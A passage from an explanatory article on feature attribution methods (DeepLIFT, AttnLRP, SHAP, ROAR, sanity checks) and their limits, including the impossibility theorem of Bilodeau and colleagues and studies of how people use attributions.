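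Explaining the reasoning and answer together includes the prompt's influence on the reasoning. But if the reasoning has 500 tokens and the answer has one, most of the credit goes to words in the prompt that affected the wording of the reasoning. Having the model generate new reasoning for each coalition measures the prompt's full effect, but takes more computation and adds random variation. A third method explains the answer in terms of the reasoning, then each important step in terms of the prompt, as a bank might trace a purchased credit score back to missed payments. This keeps the two questions separate, though errors in either stage affect the result.

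### Passing credit through a transformer

DeepLIFT needs two runs of the model and a backward pass, so it would avoid most of these costs. But its rules don't cover some of the main steps in a transformer. Attention gives each token a weighted sum of values computed from all the tokens it can draw on:

output = Σ aⱼvⱼ, where aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σ exp(sₖ)

Here vⱼ is the value from token j, sⱼ is a score for how relevant that token is, and aⱼ is the resulting attention weight. DeepLIFT's Linear rule assumes the weights are constant, but in attention they depend on the input. Suppose a token's weight rises from 0.2 at the baseline to 0.6, and its value rises from 1 to 3. Its part of the sum rises from 0.2 to 1.8, a difference of 1.6. Treating the weight as fixed at 0.6 gives the value a contribution of 1.2 and leaves 0.4 unexplained. The rule for products that Shrikumar and colleagues published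 in 2016 gives 0.8 each to the weight and the value.

Attention weights cause a separate problem because they always add up to 1. If two tokens have equal scores, each has a weight of ½. Raising the first token's score by 1.1 changes the weights to about ¾ and ¼, so the second token's weight falls even though its own score hasn't changed. The Rescale rule is for steps with a single input, so it can't assign this fall to the first token.

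Normalisation, which transformers use to keep numbers in a suitable range, has a similar effect. It typically subtracts a list's average from each number and divides by the list's standard deviation. The lists (1, −1) and (2, −2) both become (1, −1). If the first list is the baseline and an analyst treats the divisor as a constant 2, the first number gets a contribution of ½ although the output hasn't changed.

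Layer-wise relevance propagation, the older method of passing scores back through a network, now has rules for these steps. AttnLRP, a version from 2024, divides the credit for a product equally between its two factors. It replaces the formula for attention weights with a linear approximation and treats the divisor in normalisation as a constant. It distributes the output itself instead of the difference from a baseline, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a baseline text, and the contribution of ½ in the last example doesn't arise. Treating all attention weights as constants is simpler, but it gives too little credit to a word such as "not" if the word affects the output mainly by changing those weights.

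All these methods produce a number for every value in a token's embedding, and the analyst adds these numbers up to get one per token. The methods need access to the network's internals, so an outsider couldn't have used them on GPT-4o mini. SPEX needed only the probabilities of the model's answers.

### From words to the model's components

The same methods can divide an output among parts of the network instead of words. Butler and colleagues did this with *attention heads*, the units that each compute one set of attention weights. They took 96 heads from three layers of a Llama model and set the outputs of random groups to zero. The value of a coalition was the model's accuracy on 120 questions about American history. Testing 5,000 coalitions took about two and a half hours on one powerful graphics processor.

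They then kept only the heads that ProxySPEX rated most useful and tested the model on the other 111 questions. It did better than models whose heads were chosen with the lasso or by picking the best of 5,000 random groups. Interactions between heads in the same layer were larger in later layers. Removing a head is simpler than removing a word from a sentence, because setting the head's output to zero doesn't make the text ungrammatical. But later layers may still receive combinations of signals that never occur in normal use.

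Relevance patching, introduced in 2025, uses propagation rules to estimate how the output would change if an analyst replaced a component's activity on one prompt with its activity on another. This avoids a separate run for every component, which matters in models with thousands of attention heads.

### Which passage, but not which calculation

The case for token attributions is good when the user wants to know where an answer came from. If a model answers a question from 128 sentences and the attribution picks out three, the user can check whether those three support the answer. If the attribution credits an irrelevant passage, the user has reason to be suspicious. Asking the model for its reasons is a weaker check because, as Kang and colleagues point out, its explanation is another output with the same limitations as the answer.

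But finding the passage doesn't show what the model did with it. Butler and colleagues distinguish which combinations of inputs matter from how the model computes an answer from them. They see attribution as preparation for studying the computation, not as a replacement. In the trolley example, the interaction between "trolley", "pulling" and "lever" would fit a model that has memorised the original puzzle, but also one that works through the story but misses the word "away". Rewriting the story with a shopping cart and a rope could help decide between these explanations. If the model then answered correctly, memorised wording would be the more likely cause of the original mistake.

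## How an attribution can be checked

Researchers can check an attribution by changing the input and watching what the model does, for example by rewriting the trolley story. They rely on indirect tests like this because nobody has the true attributions for a real model. As Hooker, Erhan and colleagues point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), anyone who knew what mattered to the model wouldn't need to estimate it. Even full knowledge of the model doesn't determine the attributions. The moving company's rule was fully known, yet four methods based on the Shapley value gave three different answers.

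### Deleting the top-ranked features

A deletion test removes features in order of their attributions and records how fast the output falls. An insertion test starts with an empty input and puts the features back in the same order. If the ranking is good, the output should fall quickly in the first test and rise quickly in the second. Both tests take little compute, but they need something to replace the missing features, as most attribution methods do.

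Which method does best in a deletion test can depend on the values that replace the deleted columns. Chen and colleagues tested their two kinds of explanation for older men's mortality risk, one based on comparison with the general population and the other on comparison with older men. They replaced the top-ranked columns with the average values for older men. The attributions based on older men did much better, as expected, because the test made the same comparison. The result confirms that those attributions work for the comparison they were designed for, but it doesn't show that every user should make that comparison.

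For images, missingness bias is a bigger problem. Hooker and colleagues measured it using a ResNet-50 network with 76.68 per cent accuracy on ImageNet photographs. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the useful information was still in the pictures, so the original network must have failed largely because it had not been trained on such pictures. A steep fall in accuracy in a deletion test may therefore occur because the altered picture differs from the training data, not because the deleted pixels were important.

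### Retraining without them

Hooker and colleagues propose a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It ranks the pixels of every training and test picture by their attributions, replaces the top 10 to 90 per cent with the average colour, and trains new networks from scratch. The more accuracy the new networks lose, the better the ranking. Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking on three collections of photographs. Two methods that combine the attributions of 15 noisy copies of a picture, VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, did far better.

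Hooker and colleagues didn't test SHAP or DeepLIFT, but *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on Deep SHAP, using small colour photographs. Accuracy didn't fall until 70 per cent of the pixels were removed, which is a poor result.

But ROAR measures what a new model can learn from the remaining data, not what the old model used. Suppose a bank's table lists the same debt in two columns, and its model uses only the first. A correct attribution gives all the credit to that column. If an analyst deletes it and retrains the model, the new model can use the second column and do just as well, so the correct attribution looks worthless. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend deleting several different amounts of the input, because accuracy should drop sharply once every copy is gone.

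An example from Hooker and colleagues shows the same gap between what a model uses and what the data contain. They made an artificial table with 16 columns, only four of which contained any signal about the label, and ranked the other 12 highest. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly as they deleted those 12 columns, which made this backward ranking look good. With retraining, as in ROAR, accuracy held until 75 per cent of the columns had gone. They count this as a success for ROAR. However, all 16 columns share a random disturbance, typically about ten times as large as the signal, and the original model can use the 12 columns to cancel it, so deleting them does damage that model. ROAR correctly showed which columns held information about the label, but the test without retraining was closer to describing what the model used.

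ROAR also favours certain shapes. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed parts of bird photographs at random and retrained. These are the accuracies of the new networks:

| Share of picture removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 66% |
| 50% | 71% | 28% |
| 90% | 62% | 5% |

The rectangle scores as a far better explanation under ROAR than the scattered pixels do, even though both are chosen without using the model. Removing scattered pixels leaves neighbouring pixels that show much the same thing, while removing a rectangle can hide the whole bird.

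Song and colleagues then blurred the heat maps produced by real attribution methods. Blurring can't add information about the model, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the score on ROAD, a variant designed to reduce such problems, in 78 of 81. Deep SHAP's poor result may therefore be partly due to its speckled map. In the same experiment, smoothing another method's map raised its score to the level of the top-scoring methods.

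### Planted signals

A researcher can get closer to a known answer by planting a rule. This is easiest in a table, because the researcher can write the rule as a line of code and knows exactly which columns it uses. Datta and colleagues did this with discriminatory ZIP codes. Slack and colleagues also planted hidden rules about race and gender, and both LIME and SHAP failed that test.

With images, the researcher usually has to train a network and hope that it learns the intended rule. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reduces this uncertainty by putting a shape and a digit in the same picture. One network learns to name the shape and another the digit, so a good explanation should highlight a different object for each network. Gradients and guided backpropagation both passed this test, which is convincing because only the task changes while the picture stays the same. The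 test is still much easier than finding the evidence a network used in an ordinary photograph, where nobody knows which details it learned to use.

A planted rule shows which features should get credit, but seldom how much each should get. If a lender approves only applicants who are both old and well paid, a good attribution should give their postcodes no credit, but the rule doesn't determine how to divide the credit between age and income.

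### Randomising the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) test whether an attribution depends on what the model has learned. They replace a trained network's weights with random ones, all at once, layer by layer from the output, or in a single layer. If the heat map hardly changes, it can't be explaining what the weights do. For example, the gradient of a linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is (w₁, w₂), so this explanation changes whenever the weights do. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes a companion test that compares the trained network with one trained on shuffled labels.

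Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, applied the weight test to methods that pass scores backwards by modified rules. On two large networks for photographs, the scores from guided backpropagation, Deep Taylor Decomposition, PatternAttribution and the common forms of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) depended little on the later layers. DeepLIFT was the only method of this kind that passed. Integrated gradients avoids this fault because it uses ordinary gradients, and LIME and SHAP avoid it because they use only the model's outputs.

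The later layers matter because they decide which class the network chooses. Sixt and colleagues compared the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class, using a similarity measure on which identical maps score 1. The methods that failed scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. A failing method's map might look like a sensible explanation of "cat", but its map for "dog" would look almost the same.

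Many of these methods fail because they pass back only positive credit. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes 60 per cent of its credit to the unit directly below and 40 per cent to the other. If all the credit starts at "cat", the split is 60–40 after one layer, 52–48 after two and 50.4–49.6 after three. If it starts at "dog", the splits are reversed, so the two explanations soon become almost identical. Sixt and colleagues prove that long chains of such layers generally converge in this way.

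DeepLIFT also passes back negative contributions, and its rule for linear layers lets positive and negative ones affect each other. When Sixt and colleagues changed DeepLIFT to keep the two apart, it failed as well, which is good evidence for their explanation. Their result doesn't count against every form of LRP, because the basic form, which in networks of this kind equals the input multiplied by its gradient, doesn't converge.

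This test is easy to pass. A program that used a network's weights to generate random numbers would pass, even though its numbers would explain nothing. In *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021), every method in the comparison passed when all the weights were random, so the test was no help in choosing among them.

A failed check also needs careful interpretation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* found that the outcome depends on the pictures, and that guided backpropagation passed when they contained two objects. Sixt and colleagues found a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code that had kept guided backpropagation's maps identical for the early layers. Even after they fixed it, randomising the last layer didn't change the maps. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that such maps show which information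 in the input the network uses and shouldn't be read as scores for each pixel.

### An impossibility theorem

Even an exact attribution may not answer the user's question. A user may want to know how a model behaves near one input, such as whether the score would rise if an applicant owed slightly less. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a user who relies on attributions with two common properties can do no better than guess at such questions without knowing more about the model.

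SHAP and integrated gradients both have *completeness*, another name for the efficiency axiom, and *linearity*. Under linearity, if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each column, a column's attribution depends only on its own function.

The idea of the proof fits in a table with one column. Suppose an applicant owes $31,000 and the baseline is someone who owes $10,000. By completeness, debt's attribution must be the difference between their scores. Here are three possible models:

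| Model | $10,000 | $30,000 | $31,000 | $32,000 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.39 | −0.18 |
| B | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.41 | −0.18 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.39 | +0.10 |

Paying back $1,000 would raise the applicant's score under model A and lower it under model B, but debt's attribution is −0.18 in both. Models A and C behave identically near $31,000, yet their attributions have opposite signs. The attribution depends on the score at $10,000, which gives no information about the slope at $31,000. With more columns, the analyst can add a separate function for each one, and by linearity debt's attribution stays the same.

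Suppose a user who sees −0.18 answers "paying back will help" with probability p. The user is right with probability p for model A and 1 − p for model B. These probabilities add up to 1 for any p, the same total as if the user ignored the attribution and tossed a coin. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no rule based on the attribution can guarantee a better total for all the models in question.

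The theorem requires a family of models that includes piecewise linear functions, as ordinary ReLU networks do. The background data must also contain values outside the neighbourhood the user asks about. Both conditions usually hold in practice. The proof covers continuous features, such as debt, but Bilodeau and colleagues say it extends to columns with enough distinct values.

Training may rarely produce a model like B, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied simple one-variable functions of the form axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn at random. In the case they analyse, the attribution's sign disagrees with the direction of the slope for between a quarter and a half of the functions.

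A Shapley value of zero can be as misleading as a negative one. If a model's score at $10,000 were also 0.40, debt would get a value of 0 even though the score changed with every dollar near $31,000. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival, a conclusion the values alone don't justify.

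The theorem concerns a problem that can arise even when attribution methods agree, although Sarpong and Commey describe it as proof that they must disagree. SHAP, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT would all give −0.18 for both model A and model B, so the applicant could not tell from that value which model was used.

### Questions that escape the theorem

An attribution of −0.18 means that the applicant's score would be exactly 0.18 higher if she owed $10,000. With several columns, a Shapley value averages many such comparisons, so it can help explain why two applicants received different scores. It doesn't show how a small change in either applicant's data would affect their score.

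Simple models also avoid this problem. In a linear model the slope is the same everywhere, so a comparison with a distant baseline also shows the effect of a small change. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) generalizes this idea. It starts with all the functions that a model could be, given its prediction, and keeps only those that would also produce the explanation. The explanation is *informative* if the remaining set is less complex than the original, measured by how well its functions can fit random labels.

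By this measure, SHAP is informative about shallow decision trees but not about decision trees in general. Günther and colleagues work only with tables, so named columns alone don't make an explanation informative. They suggest that a bank could disclose that its model is simple, or attest that an explanation holds for a whole region around the applicant. Without such additions, they doubt that these explanations would be appropriate under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation. However, their result is about a single explanation, and an auditor who collects thousands may learn much more.

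One such use is deciding which columns to drop, often those with the lowest average absolute SHAP values. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that this can go wrong by constructing a model whose first column gets exactly 0 for every possible real row, although the output clearly depends on that column. Marginal removal also runs the model on impossible rows, and the outputs for those rows hide the column's effect.

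They fix this by shuffling each column separately before running Kernel SHAP. The method then explains impossible rows as well as real ones, and they prove that a column with a small average has little effect. Software in practical use rarely has such a guarantee. The method is somewhat cautious, since a column that matters only in impossible rows can get a high average and stay in the table for no practical reason.

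*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking of correlated columns can be at once faithful to each model, stable across retraining, and complete. Another response to these theorems is to drop axioms. *Prospector Heads* (2024) does this with a method that deliberately lacks completeness and linearity, but avoiding the conditions of Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem doesn't by itself make an attribution reliable.

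For a specific question, it is often better to test the model directly. The bank can enter $30,000 and read the new score to learn whether paying back $1,000 would help. It can try several nearby amounts to learn whether the score responds to a column at all near her value. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and the bank wants to detect a 1 per cent change in output when the input moves by up to 5 per cent. Bilodeau and colleagues give a formula by which five runs detect such a change more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. For ten pixels changing together, they put the number of runs needed at roughly 20,000.

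Direct tests therefore suit tables better than images, where a meaningful change involves many pixels at once. They also require the user to know what to test. An attribution can suggest which of 50 columns to investigate, and a direct test can then show how the model uses it.

### The same methods on tables and images

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran the same methods on five tables and three collections of small images. They trained ten neural networks for each data set and chose 20 test examples. For each example, they moved one feature by up to a tenth of its range in either direction, and recorded whether increasing it raised the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. They then checked how well the attributions predicted these results. Unlike the synthetic benchmark described earlier, this experiment used the same two tests for every data set.

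All the methods were close to random guessing on images. SHAP and integrated gradients were also close to guessing on tables in almost every case, but gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, sometimes did much better. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks for tables were simpler, so a local slope described them better.

This supports the claim that attributions in general work better on tables, but Shapley values showed no such advantage. The comparison also puts images at a disadvantage, because it tested single pixels, which rarely matter alone, while the SHAP software hid whole groups of pixels at a time. Attributions for images might have done better in a test with patches or objects. The experiment did not include DeepLIFT, QII, text or audio.

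### People using attributions

An accurate attribution can still mislead its reader. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) cites a study by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists misused tools such as SHAP and relied on them too much. Bansal and colleagues found that even a wrong explanation can increase some users' trust in a model. Both findings are consistent with the study by Weerts and colleagues, which found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge predictions.

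Arora and colleagues tested people's understanding of a text model more directly, by asking them to edit hotel reviews so that BERT became less confident of its classification but the opinion stayed clear to a human reader. Attributions from LIME and integrated gradients didn't help participants. They did significantly better with the coefficients of a linear model trained to imitate BERT. This is probably because an attribution scores only the words already in a review, while an editor also needs to know how possible replacements would affect BERT's output.

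Galinkin cites Ghassemi and colleagues' point that a heat map of a medical image can mark a region without showing what in that region the model used. A doctor who sees a highlighted tumour can't tell whether its edge, brightness or size mattered. A table might have a separate column for each, which should make its attributions easier to use, but none of these studies gave people the same task with both kinds of data.

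Galinkin concludes that adopting such methods may be worse than not using them. The evidence about misplaced trust is a good reason for caution, but the studies cover different methods and tasks, and they don't show whether a loan officer makes better or worse decisions with Shapley values than without them.
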